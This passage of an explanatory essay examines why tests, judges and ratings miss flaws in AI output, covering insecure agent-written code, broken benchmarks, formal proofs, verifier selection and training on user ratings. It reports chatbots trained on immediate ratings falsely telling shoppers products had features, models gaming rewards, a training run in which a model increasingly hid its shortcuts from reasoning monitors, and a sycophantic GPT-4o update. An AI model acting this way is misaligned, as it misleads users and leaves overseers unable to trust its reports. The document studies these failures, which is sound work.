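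An earlier benchmark gave a similar result. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026; first released in December 2025) tested agents on 186 tasks from Python projects. Vibe coding means describing what you want and accepting the agent's code with little review. The setup that produced the most working code used Claude 4 Sonnet. It solved 57.0% of the tasks, but its solutions both worked and were secure on only 11.8% of them, so 79.3% of its working solutions were vulnerable.

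One of those solutions was a password check for Django, a popular web framework. The secure version does some fake work when an account has no usable password, so that it always takes about the same time to respond. The agent's version returned immediately for those accounts, which would let an attacker work out which usernames exist by timing the responses. A test that covers only whether the check accepts or rejects the password would not detect this flaw.

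The two benchmarks use different tasks and prompts, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of progress. Zhao and colleagues included a general reminder about security in their prompts, while Wu and colleagues did not in their main runs. Wu's team later repeated the tasks with four of the agents, adding one sentence that asked for secure code.

| Model | Working, no reminder | Working, with reminder | Working and secure, no reminder | Working and secure, with reminder |
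|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 87.6% | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 87.6% | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 91.8% | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 70.4% | 18.0% | 19.1% |

With the reminder, about 47% of GPT-5.6-Sol's working code was vulnerable. That is probably the fairer figure to compare with the earlier 79.3%, and it suggests that agents have improved more than the headline results imply. The reminder is only one sentence, so anyone who uses a coding agent should probably include it.

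The reminder hardly helped with flaws that depend on an unwritten policy, such as which data a response may reveal. In the main runs, the agents' code was functional and secure in 34.3% of attempts at memory-safety tasks, where the danger is reading or writing outside the memory allocated to the program's data. On tasks about exposing information, 0.7% of attempts met both standards. A careful programmer checks memory limits without being asked, but can't tell from the code whether the firm's receptionist may see a client's bank details.

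The code already in a project also affects whether agents write secure code. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents identical tasks in two versions of real C and C++ projects. When similar code elsewhere in the project was insecure, the share of secure solutions was 35.4 percentage points lower on average. When asked to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. A review step therefore seems worthwhile, although this test used only vulnerable code and so doesn't show how often the agents would wrongly flag secure code.

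### Working code that maintainers reject

Functional tests also don't check whether people can understand and change the code later. For example, an agent might copy the same 50 lines into four places. The program passes its tests, but someone who later fixes a bug in those lines might miss one of the copies.

In a March 2026 study, four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes to the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. Maintainers decide which changes a project accepts. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses automated tests to grade solutions to real software problems, and 265 of the changes had passed those tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

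The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, and they accepted 68% of them. The researchers divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a rate of 34% would become a score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests. The average score from the automated tests was 24 percentage points higher than the adjusted score from the maintainers.

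"Good enough to accept" isn't a precise rule, since the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes that their own projects had once approved. The maintainers also estimated how close each change was to being acceptable, and about 85% of the human changes were at least 80% of the way there. The gap between the tests and the maintainers was about the same under this more lenient standard, so the maintainers' strictness doesn't explain it.

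Some rejections were for style or needless length. Others were for functional failures that the tests had missed, where the change broke something else in the project or didn't fix the original problem.

The researchers think better prompting could solve many of the problems, and they don't claim that agents can't write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally get comments and revise. The maintainers covered only three of the benchmark's 12 projects and couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks. However, they ignored missing tests, which helped the agents.

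The newest models in the study, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025, so current agents may do considerably better. A maintainer's approval is also a proxy for maintainability. Measuring maintainability directly would require following the accepted changes for several years and recording how much trouble they caused.

### Tests that are wrong

Tests sometimes reject good code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark OpenAI had recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

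Software flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Five experienced engineers then reviewed each one and judged 249, or 34.1% of the benchmark, to be broken. A separate review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

Some of the tests checked for details that the instructions never mentioned. For example, a test that calls a function named `get_total` will fail a correct solution whose function is named `compute_total`. Other tests covered so little of the requested feature that an incomplete solution could pass, which the engineers considered the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks. Both problems arose because developers wrote the tests to confirm one particular change, often after a long discussion, and never meant them to judge every possible solution.

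Broken tasks can also inflate a score. If 30% of a benchmark's tasks are broken, a model can earn at most 70% from the sound ones. A model that scored 80.3% must therefore have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. It may have passed some of them legitimately, by guessing an unstated requirement. Other passes may come from incomplete solutions, or from models that have learned to satisfy tests without doing the task.

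### Proving a property for every input

A proof can cover all the inputs that a test suite leaves out. In formal verification, someone states a property of a program in a precise mathematical language and writes a proof that the program has it. A small program called a proof checker then confirms that each step follows from the ones before. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing these proofs is an excellent job for a language model, because if the model writes nonsense, the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again.

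The cost of such proofs used to limit them to a few critical systems. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a joint project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The project started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of semi-random inputs and watch for crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the method worked roughly like this:

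1. The researchers took a fuzz test and compiled it, with the library code it uses, for a type of processor called RISC-V.
2. They restated the test's expected outcome as a property of the compiled program: for any input under 64 MB, it finishes normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check.
3. Claude wrote a proof of that property.
4. The core of Rocq, a well-established proof checker, accepted or rejected the proof.

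The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing can only ever try a tiny fraction of them. For 239 fuzz tests, the proofs cover all of them. The work took a few weeks and produced about 180 million lines of proof, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian technology news report. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One bug, in the XML-reading library libexpat, let certain inputs make the program write past the end of its allotted memory.

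The guarantee applies to a mathematical model of a RISC-V computer running one thread at a time with a fixed amount of memory, so it doesn't cover bugs caused by threads interfering with each other or by real hardware misbehaving. It also covers only the parts of each library that the fuzz tests reach, and Claude couldn't prove some of the targets.

The choice of processor is also a practical limit, since x86 chips are much more widely used and harder to model. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) reports a machine-checked proof about an entire x86 program running on Linux. Both projects work on the compiled program, so nobody has to trust that the compiler translated the source code correctly.

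The property being checked usually matters more than the processor. A law firm's search tool could be proven never to crash and still be open to SQL injection, because an injected query can return every client's record without causing a crash.

More ambitious properties also have gaps. In *log who watches the watchers*, kirancodes quotes a central theorem about a verified compression library, which is that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte gives back the original. This guarantee is valuable, but a "compressor" that returned its input unchanged would also satisfy it. By itself, the theorem also doesn't cover damaged or malicious files, since it applies only to files that the library's own compressor produced.

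A specification can also fail to match the thing it describes. In the Anthropic project, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that it followed a formal specification of Python's behavior. The researchers then compared it with the standard Python interpreter on more than 1.7 million random programs. The results matched on 99.95% of the programs and differed on roughly 850. The differences were known edge cases, but finding them took testing, because a proof only compares the code with the specification.

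Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that as proofs become easier to produce, deciding what to prove becomes the hard part. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the field but points out that people mean very different things by "formally verified". A customer should ask which property the proof covers, for which inputs, and under what assumptions about the machine.

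### Turning a hidden flaw into a test

Developers could test for any of these defects once they know about it. For SQL injection, they can write a test that types a quotation mark into the search box and run it on every future version of the tool. The test carries out the attack itself, so they don't have to wait for a real one, whereas the firm has to wait for a court to rule on its client's case. Wu and colleagues wrote security tests of this kind, with an average of about seven per vulnerability.

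A programmer can also state a general rule and have software test it on many inputs, a method called property-based testing. For the search tool, the rule might be that a search returns only records whose name matches the text the user typed. Random text would soon include a quotation mark, which would break the query. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues built an agent that works out such rules from the code itself. It found bugs in NumPy, SciPy and Pandas, three of the most widely used Python packages, so software can help specify which defects to test for.

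The reply is largely right about familiar kinds of flaw, but weaker for flaws nobody has thought of yet. Security tests can prove that a program is vulnerable, as Sun and colleagues point out, but passing them shows only that those particular attacks failed. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes bugs that break the unstated rules of how a program should work and rarely trigger the signals that automated tools rely on.

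Agents are also unreliable at predicting which flaws to look for. Zhao and colleagues had an agent choose the likely weaknesses from a list before it wrote code. It chose 7.2 per task on average, when only about one applied. Even so, for the solutions that worked but were insecure, it had named just 56% of the relevant weaknesses. Telling the agent the right weakness raised the share of working and secure solutions only from 11.8% to 15.1%. An agent that has been told about a flaw can still introduce it, but a test for that flaw would catch the failure.

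Maintainability is harder to test. A program can flag duplicated code or a badly formatted name, but it can't determine whether a design will suit the changes people want in three years. The policy flaws can't be tested until the firm sets a policy. Once it has decided which client records its receptionist may see, a programmer can write the test in a few minutes.

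## Selecting and training outputs to pass a check

Developers use tests and judges to reject bad outputs. They can also have a model retry until an output passes, keep the highest-scoring of many outputs, or train the model to score higher. These last three uses each change which outputs reach the checker, so error rates measured on ordinary outputs may no longer be a good guide.

The citation checker in the earlier example passed one in five of the citations that didn't support their claims. Suppose the law firm needs a case for an argument that no court has ever accepted, and its model proposes cases until one passes. None of the cases supports the argument, but if the checker's errors are independent, there is a 67% chance that at least one of the first five passes (1 − 0.8^5), even though the checker is as accurate as before.

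### How many accepted outputs are right

The share of accepted outputs that are right depends on the model's success rate p, the checker's false-rejection rate m and its false-acceptance rate f:

p(1−m) / (p(1−m) + (1−p)f)

The numerator is the fraction of all outputs that are right and pass. The denominator adds the wrong ones that pass.

Suppose a model solves a hard problem 1% of the time, and the checker accepts every right answer and 2% of the wrong ones. In 10,000 attempts, it accepts all 100 right answers and 198 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so only about 34% of the accepted answers are right. If the model solved the problem half the time, 98% of the accepted answers would be right. A developer who tests a checker on easy problems can therefore greatly overestimate how reliable its accepted answers will be on hard ones.

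For 90% of accepted answers to the hard problem to be right, the false-acceptance rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.11%. If that rate were zero, every accepted answer would be right, however rarely the model succeeded. This is why retrying works so well for formal proofs.

### Retrying until something passes

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for the chance that N attempts end in a right answer that the checker accepts:

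(a/s) × (1 − (1−s)^N)

Here s is the chance that a single attempt passes, and a is the chance that it passes and is right. The first factor, a/s, is the share from the previous formula. More attempts increase only the second factor, the chance that anything passes at all. For the hard problem, the results are:

| Attempts | Something passes | Accepted answer is right | Accepted answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
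| 1 | 3.0% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 26.1% | 8.8% | 17.3% |
| 100 | 95.1% | 31.9% | 63.2% |
| No limit | 100% | 33.6% | 66.4% |

In every row, about 34% of the accepted answers are right. Retrying is still worthwhile if wrong answers do no harm, because it raises the chance of getting a right one from 1% to 34%. Lu and colleagues call this 33-percentage-point increase the verifier gain. But retrying also raises the chance of accepting a wrong answer from 2% to 66%, which would make it a bad choice for a firm that files every answer that passes the check.

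On a mix of easy and hard problems, retrying lowers the share of accepted answers that are right. Suppose the model solves half the problems 50% of the time and the other half 1% of the time. With one attempt per problem, about 94% of accepted answers are right, because few answers to the hard problems pass. If the model retries until every problem has an accepted answer, that share falls to 66%.

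*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found this pattern in code that passes its tests but has subtle bugs. Models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, and false acceptances were more likely on the tasks that remained. When wrong acceptances were penalized, there was a best number of attempts, after which trying again did more harm than good.

In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) had human experts review mathematics solutions that an automatic check had accepted. The experts rejected 28% of solutions to problems where two attempts were enough to get a pass, 35% where it took three or four, and 49% where it took five to eight. Two language models also reviewed the solutions and rejected only 24% and 13% of the five-to-eight-attempt group, so an audit by either model would have badly understated the problem.

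Even a fairly accurate checker loses much of its value when it chooses among many outputs. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) describes a small model that answered 20.9% of school mathematics problems correctly on a single try. When a perfect checker chose from 32 answers to each problem, accuracy rose to 77.2%. With 10% of the checker's verdicts reversed, accuracy was 53.1%, and with 30% reversed, it was 28.7%. A checker that looked only at the format of the answer reached 21.3%, hardly better than choosing at random.

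If every problem were equally hard, the share formula would predict about 70% for the checker with 10% of its verdicts reversed. The real figure was probably lower because the problems varied in difficulty. For about 23% of them, none of the 32 answers was right, so any answer the checker accepted was wrong.

Adding more judges doesn't necessarily help. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500 passed at least six of eight model judges. A majority vote makes such answers more certain to pass. Voting lowers the share of accepted answers that are right whenever it raises the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a larger factor than the rate for right ones. For example, if voting raised the rate from 10% to 15% for wrong answers and from 80% to 96% for right ones, the share would fall, because the first rate rose by half and the second by a fifth. Iyengar found that real judges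 met this condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

### Picking the highest score

Many checkers return a score, and the developer keeps the output that scores best. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) measured how this affects true quality as the number of candidates grows. Each task was to find a program that gave the same results as a hidden program of four steps, such as adding one or squaring. A candidate's true score was the number of matching results on eight inputs. A weak verifier, trained on 1,000 random programs with known scores, predicted that score from the candidate's length and the steps it contained, without running it.

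Randomly chosen candidates had an average true score of 0.079. Running 2,048 candidates and choosing the best raised this to 0.831. When candidates were instead selected using the weak verifier, its predicted scores kept rising as the number of candidates grew, but the true score peaked at around 512 candidates and had fallen to 0.104 by 2,048.

A high predicted score can come from a good program or from an overestimate. Large overestimates are rare among a handful of random programs, but there are bound to be some among thousands, and those rank at the top. So the verifier's average error on random programs poorly predicts its error on the top-ranked program.

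Reddy M and Karmakar then wrote down ten predictions and repeated the work with about ten billion possible programs. According to their own table, five predictions held, one held in part, three failed, and one had a test that proved invalid.

The true score of the weak verifier's choices levelled off, at 0.191 with 256 candidates and 0.184 with 4,096, a difference that could be chance. One failed prediction was that this score would again fall. It did fall as a share of the score a perfect verifier's choices would have received, from 94% to 32%.

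The other two failures concerned a formula for how many candidates a weak verifier needs. If scores follow a bell curve and the verifier's scores have a correlation of ρ with true quality, it needs roughly N^(1/ρ²) candidates to do as well as a perfect verifier does with N. At a correlation of 0.5, matching a perfect verifier with 16 candidates would take 16^4 = 65,536 candidates. In simulations with N set to 4, 8 and 16, the number needed was 8 to 24 times smaller than predicted, because the formula is accurate only for very large numbers of candidates. The theory also failed on the program task, where a verifier with a correlation of about 0.5 achieved 32% of a perfect verifier's score instead of the predicted half.

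The invalid test was meant to show that results would also decline with a stronger verifier. It compared the final result with the highest of 13 noisy measurements, so even a steadily rising curve would look like a decline.

The size of the effect evidently depends on the task, and these are toy programs. But the same thing happened when Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote real Python programs and also judged them without running them. The quality of the program the judge chose fell from 83.5% of the best candidate's quality with two candidates to 72.9% with 32. Nobody had asked the model to write deceptive code, but on 13% of the problems where the candidates differed in quality, ordinary sampling produced at least one program that the judge rated 0.8 or higher and that scored 0.2 or lower when run.

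### Training against a fixed verifier

Training uses the score as a reward and adjusts the model to raise it, so errors in the verifier can affect everything the model writes afterwards. Reddy M and Karmakar trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write Python programs under four kinds of reward. In two of the runs, they updated the learned verifier every 25 steps using a tenth of the recent outputs, which they checked either by having a model judge them or by running them.

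| Source of the reward | Reward at the end | True score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Learned verifier, never updated | 0.615 | 0.063 |
| Learned verifier, updated with a judge's estimates | 0.530 | 0.288 |
| Learned verifier, updated with test results | 0.528 | 0.397 |
| The tests themselves | 0.460 | 0.460 |

The run with the highest reward produced the worst programs. Its true score rose to 0.617 and then collapsed while the reward kept rising, so a developer watching only the reward would have seen steady progress. The table covers one run of each kind, with a deliberately simple verifier, and the figures would differ in other setups.

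Reddy M and Karmakar also predicted that the verifier's error on the outputs they ran would indicate when reward and true score were diverging. They expected a correlation of at least 0.5 but found 0.06. Until someone finds a better indicator, it seems safer to track the true score on a sample of outputs.

### Which programmed rewards drift furthest

A reward computed by ordinary code can drift from its purpose too. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, rates several by their proxy gap, meaning how far a model can raise the reward without getting better at the task:

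| Task | What the program measures | Proxy gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Match with the correct answer | Low |
| Finding an object in a picture | Overlap with the correct area | Low |
| Fixing real software (SWE-bench) | Whether the tests pass | Low |
| Other coding tasks | Whether the tests pass | Low to medium |
| Answering questions by searching | Word overlap with a reference answer | Medium |
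| Searching well | Use of sources, cost and repetition | High |
| Filling in web forms | Final state, plus credit for steps on the way | High |

Checking for a correct answer in mathematics measures nearly the goal itself, but the gap between measurement and goal is large when a program rewards signs of good work. For example, a program might reward an agent for reaching the review page of a web form. An agent that reaches this page is usually close to submitting the form, but it may never do so.

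Developers reward such steps because rewarding only the finished form may teach the agent nothing. If every attempt fails, they all earn zero, so the reward doesn't distinguish near misses from hopeless attempts. As a compromise, Verma rewards progress only when a program confirms it from the state of the page, for example by checking that the fields contain the right values. The agent can earn efficiency rewards only after it has made confirmed progress or finished the task.

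These ratings are one practitioner's judgments from training runs on one or a few processors. The low rating for SWE-bench looks generous, because the projects' maintainers would have rejected many of the changes that passed its tests. Verma lists the usual failure on SWE-bench as every attempt in a group scoring zero. A model that rarely passes the tests provides little evidence of how passing them differs from fixing the software.

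### When training changes the measurement

In October 2026, Google described a training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working on a problem. Google wanted to know how this affected the model's shortcuts (ways of earning the reward without doing the task as intended) and whether the model still mentioned them.

A passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small run, not part of any production model, in which the training process had access to the model's reasoning. During training, open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the terms the model used, fell by 61%, while features of the solutions that tend to go with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In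 a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop.

Suppose a monitor counts the shortcuts mentioned in a model's reasoning. Of 100 shortcuts taken at the start of training, about 89 appear in the reasoning. If shortcuts increased by 26%, as those features did, there would be 126 at the end of training, and about 80 would appear in the reasoning. The monitor's count would fall by 10% even though the model took more shortcuts.

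A falling count can therefore mean that the model takes fewer shortcuts or that it mentions them less often. To tell which, developers need a second measurement that training doesn't reward or penalize, such as a separate examination of the solutions.

### What stronger verifiers achieve

Not every verifier fails when developers select from many candidates. In the larger program task, Reddy M and Karmakar also tried a stronger learned verifier, whose scores correlated with true quality at about 0.77. The true score of its choices kept rising, from 0.056 with one candidate to 0.357 with 4,096. With real Python programs, the choices of a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, fell only from 85.5% of the best available quality with two candidates to 82.1% with 32, a change that could be due to chance.

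This result shows robustness over the range they tested, contrary to what they had expected. But the stronger learned verifier still fell from 94% to 59% of what a perfect one would have achieved, so much of the extra computing was wasted. Many of the Python problems were also easy for the model that wrote the programs, and 32 candidates is a mild test compared with a long training run.

Updating a verifier with real results also helped, though less reliably. It raised the true score in the program tasks and in the training run, but made no difference when a judge chose among Python programs, probably because the judge's first choice was already perfect on 34 of the 40 problems. The method also depends on getting true results quickly. A computer can run a program in seconds, but a developer who trains a model on user satisfaction has only the user's opinion at the end of the conversation,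 before anyone knows how the advice turned out.

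## Advice and companionship judged after the conversation

A user who rates a conversation as soon as it ends is partly predicting how the advice will turn out, and the advice itself affects that prediction. A chatbot that makes a bad choice sound good can earn a higher rating than one that describes the choice accurately.

### One purchase, rated before the outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied this problem with a shopping chatbot. A customer is choosing among three products, such as televisions, and has one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution. Only the chatbot has the list of features, so the customer has to ask. After the customer decides, a formula scores the result:

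- 0 if they bought nothing;
- −1 if they bought a product that doesn't meet the requirement;
- the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price they paid, if they bought a suitable one.

Liang and colleagues call this score the true utility. In one test, television A cost $1,860 and television C cost $1,438, and both had 8K resolution. Television B cost $1,010, but the chatbot had no information about its resolution. Buying C scores 1, and buying A scores 1,438/1,860, or 0.77. Buying B scores −1 if it turns out not to have 8K. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings wrote that B had 8K, and the customer bought it.

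The team trained two small open models, with about seven and eight billion parameters. A larger model played the customers, who talked to the chatbots of two shops, decided what to buy, and picked the shop with the better service before learning how the purchase had turned out. During training, satisfaction rose while true utility fell. With one training method, the smaller model ended with an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, and an average utility of −0.71. Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so at least 71% of the simulated customers must have bought something that didn't meet their requirement.

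In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) later gave the larger of the two chatbots 1,200 shopping scenarios, each in three versions, and counted how often it told customers that a product had the feature they wanted.

| What the chatbot knew | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed the feature after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
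| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The three versions were equally common, so the chatbot had grounds for about 73% of these claims before training and 39% after. The model's answers to separate multiple-choice questions suggest that it still had the right information but relied on it less when answering customers. A program with the list of features could have caught the unsupported claims before customers read them.

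### Rating the advice after the outcome

The obvious remedy is to ask for the rating later. Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and bad advice could hurt someone in the meantime, so the *RLHS* team simulates them:

1. The customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy.
2. A model acting as a simulator reveals the result, for example that the television doesn't have 8K.
3. The customer rates the conversation with this knowledge.
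4. The developer trains the chatbot on that rating.

Suppose a television lacks 8K. If the chatbot says the television has it, the customer might give 5 out of 5 before delivery and 1 afterwards. If the chatbot tells the truth, the customer might give 3 both times. Training on the early rating favors the lie by two points, while training on the later one favors the truth by two.

This works only if the simulator doesn't read the conversation. The chatbot can then affect the outcome only through what the customer buys, so it gains nothing by raising false hopes. Even a weak simulator helped. The small model that had ended with a utility of −0.71 reached 0.18 when a large model simulated the outcomes, and 0.12 when it simulated them itself. But if a simulator made the same mistake every time, training would still favor advice that works only in the simulation.

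The simulation also has to run far enough ahead. Suppose each step into the future counts for γ times as much as the one before, and the value of a step can vary by at most R. If a developer compares two chatbots on only the first N steps after the conversation, the error in the difference between them is at most

γ^(N+1) × R/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, the two chatbots can differ by up to 10. The error can reach 3.1 after ten steps, but no more than 0.05 after 50. One step is enough to find out whether a television has 8K, but advice about a career might need many, and each simulated step can add mistakes that the formula leaves out.

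Another weakness is that customers usually learn only about the product they bought. In one failure, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models had them, one for $950 and the other for $770. The chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the $950 one, and the customer bought it. That dishwasher had the right racks, so even a rating after delivery wouldn't reflect the $180 the customer could have saved.

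Liang and colleagues also tested the two kinds of training on 200 people. Each person used one chatbot to make a single imaginary purchase and rated it. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
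| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (returning the product) | 64% | 23% |

The chatbots' ratings were nearly tied before the outcome and more than a point apart afterwards, so a company couldn't have used the earlier ratings to choose between them.

The evidence is good for this task, but shopping for a feature is unusually easy to judge afterwards. The models were small, and a model played the customers in nearly all the training and testing. In a separate check, the simulated customer's preferences matched those of most human participants in all ten scenarios, which is encouraging, but ten is a small sample. The simulator could look up the answer in a table of features. The law firm has no such table for its client's lawsuit, so a simulated verdict would be only as good as the model's prediction of what a court would do.

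### Effects that build up over weeks

Personal advice can do harm even when it contains no false statements and a reviewer would accept every reply. Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026) point out in *Affective AI Safety* that content moderation is mainly suited to catching individual harmful replies and can miss emotional harm that builds up over a long series of acceptable ones.

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, give the example of someone who keeps asking whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply might acknowledge the person's distress and offer a plausible interpretation, but over many sessions the person might find it harder to consider other explanations. Li and colleagues present this as a possibility to investigate, and they warn against treating every change in a user as harm, since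 good advice changes people too.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies of sycophancy, defined as actively affirming a user's views and reasoning. In the longest study, the researchers randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, all based on GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Participants with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which uncritical support could have bad consequences.

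After each session, users of the sycophantic chatbot felt better and more understood than users of the neutral one, found the conversation more helpful and were more inclined to follow the advice. A developer who looked only at these ratings would have chosen the sycophantic version. Over the three weeks, however, its users were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for the neutral group. The researchers detected no change in how much time they spent with other people.

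The difference in social satisfaction is small, at d = 0.20, or a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's scores vary). If the scores follow a bell curve, a random user of the neutral chatbot would be more satisfied than a random user of the sycophantic one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the chatbots had the same effect. Nobody could detect this difference by reading one person's conversations, and interviewing that person wouldn't help much, because they can't know how they would have felt after three weeks with a different chatbot.

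The sycophantic chatbot may have reduced satisfaction by changing what people compared their friends with. Users of the neutral chatbot felt 0.56 points more understood by people than by the chatbot, while the gap in the sycophantic group was 0.13. This narrower gap statistically accounted for 41% of the drop in satisfaction. That explanation is less certain than the drop itself, because the researchers could randomly assign the chatbots but not how understood people felt. In a test with 1,099 participants, they also found no sign that one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made users think worse of the people they were in conflict with.

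Social satisfaction was an exploratory outcome, so this result needs to be replicated. Three of the four main outcomes (feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility, and seeing oneself as better than average) did not differ significantly between the sycophantic and neutral groups. On the fourth, people normally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was significantly weaker, by 0.37 points, in the sycophantic group. Three weeks is too short to tell whether the effects would grow, level off or fade.

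Letting users choose might not solve the problem. In a separate study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three chatbots, without labels, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were more likely than people who chose another to say their choice had understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

### A year with companion chatbots

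Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, followed people for much longer. They surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking with invented characters, and invited them to a second survey about a year later. Only 439 (37.1%) completed it, and most of the others had left the website where they were recruited. People who had used the chatbots most intensively at the start and people with higher well-being were less likely to return. The researchers adjusted for these differences, but adjustment can't fully make up for the missing answers.

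Chatbot use at the start had no significant direct link with well-being a year later, but the researchers found a very small indirect link through time spent with other people. At the second survey, intensive users spent less time with others in person (standardized coefficient −0.17), and people who spent more time with others had higher well-being (about 0.14). Multiplying the two coefficients shows that, by this route, someone whose chatbot use was one standard deviation above average would have well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower.

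Even this small link might not be an effect of the chatbots. The researchers asked about current chatbot use, time with others and well-being in the same survey, so they can't tell whether chatbots replaced company or people with less company turned to chatbots. The three-week trial is better evidence about cause because it assigned people at random, and it found no change in time with others. But its participants used a chatbot for advice on a schedule, and a year of voluntary companionship may have different effects.

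### An update that passed its checks

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this version passed its checks. Standard tests of the model's behavior generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt that the behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy that could confirm their suspicion. It released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

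One cause was probably a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately. The trial before release also relied on these ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage, so it measured much the same thing as the new reward and was unlikely to reveal that the reward was misleading.

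The expert testers were less affected by this problem because they could judge the model's behavior themselves. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns like the testers' block a release even when the metrics were good.

Sycophancy is a known flaw, so testing for it is sensible. A developer can describe a bad plan to the model and check whether the model endorses it. This measures how the model behaves, which is only a proxy for how it affects people. Ibrahim's team could detect the drop in social satisfaction only because they kept surveying people for three weeks and had a neutral group for comparison.

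### Training on later outcomes

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* that companies should offer at least one optional mode trained and evaluated on users' long-term well-being. Possible measures include regret and progress toward the user's goals. Users could ask the model to act as a coach that challenges them, and could overrule it when they disagree.

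The main technical difficulty is working out which replies contributed to a later outcome. Suppose someone has 40 conversations with a chatbot, each with ten replies, and reports three months later that they regret leaving their job. The developer has one piece of feedback for 400 replies, and the person might have left anyway. A thumbs-up comes immediately and applies to a particular reply, so it is much easier to use in training, even if it measures the wrong thing.

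Hindsight simulation would provide faster feedback, but the simulator would have to predict how a person's life will go, which is far harder than looking up a television's resolution.

Some people would probably choose such a mode, since 45.4% of participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' choice study preferred the neutral or challenging chatbot. But an optional mode can't help people who don't choose it, and they may include those who would benefit most.

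### Covert persuasion in ordinary use

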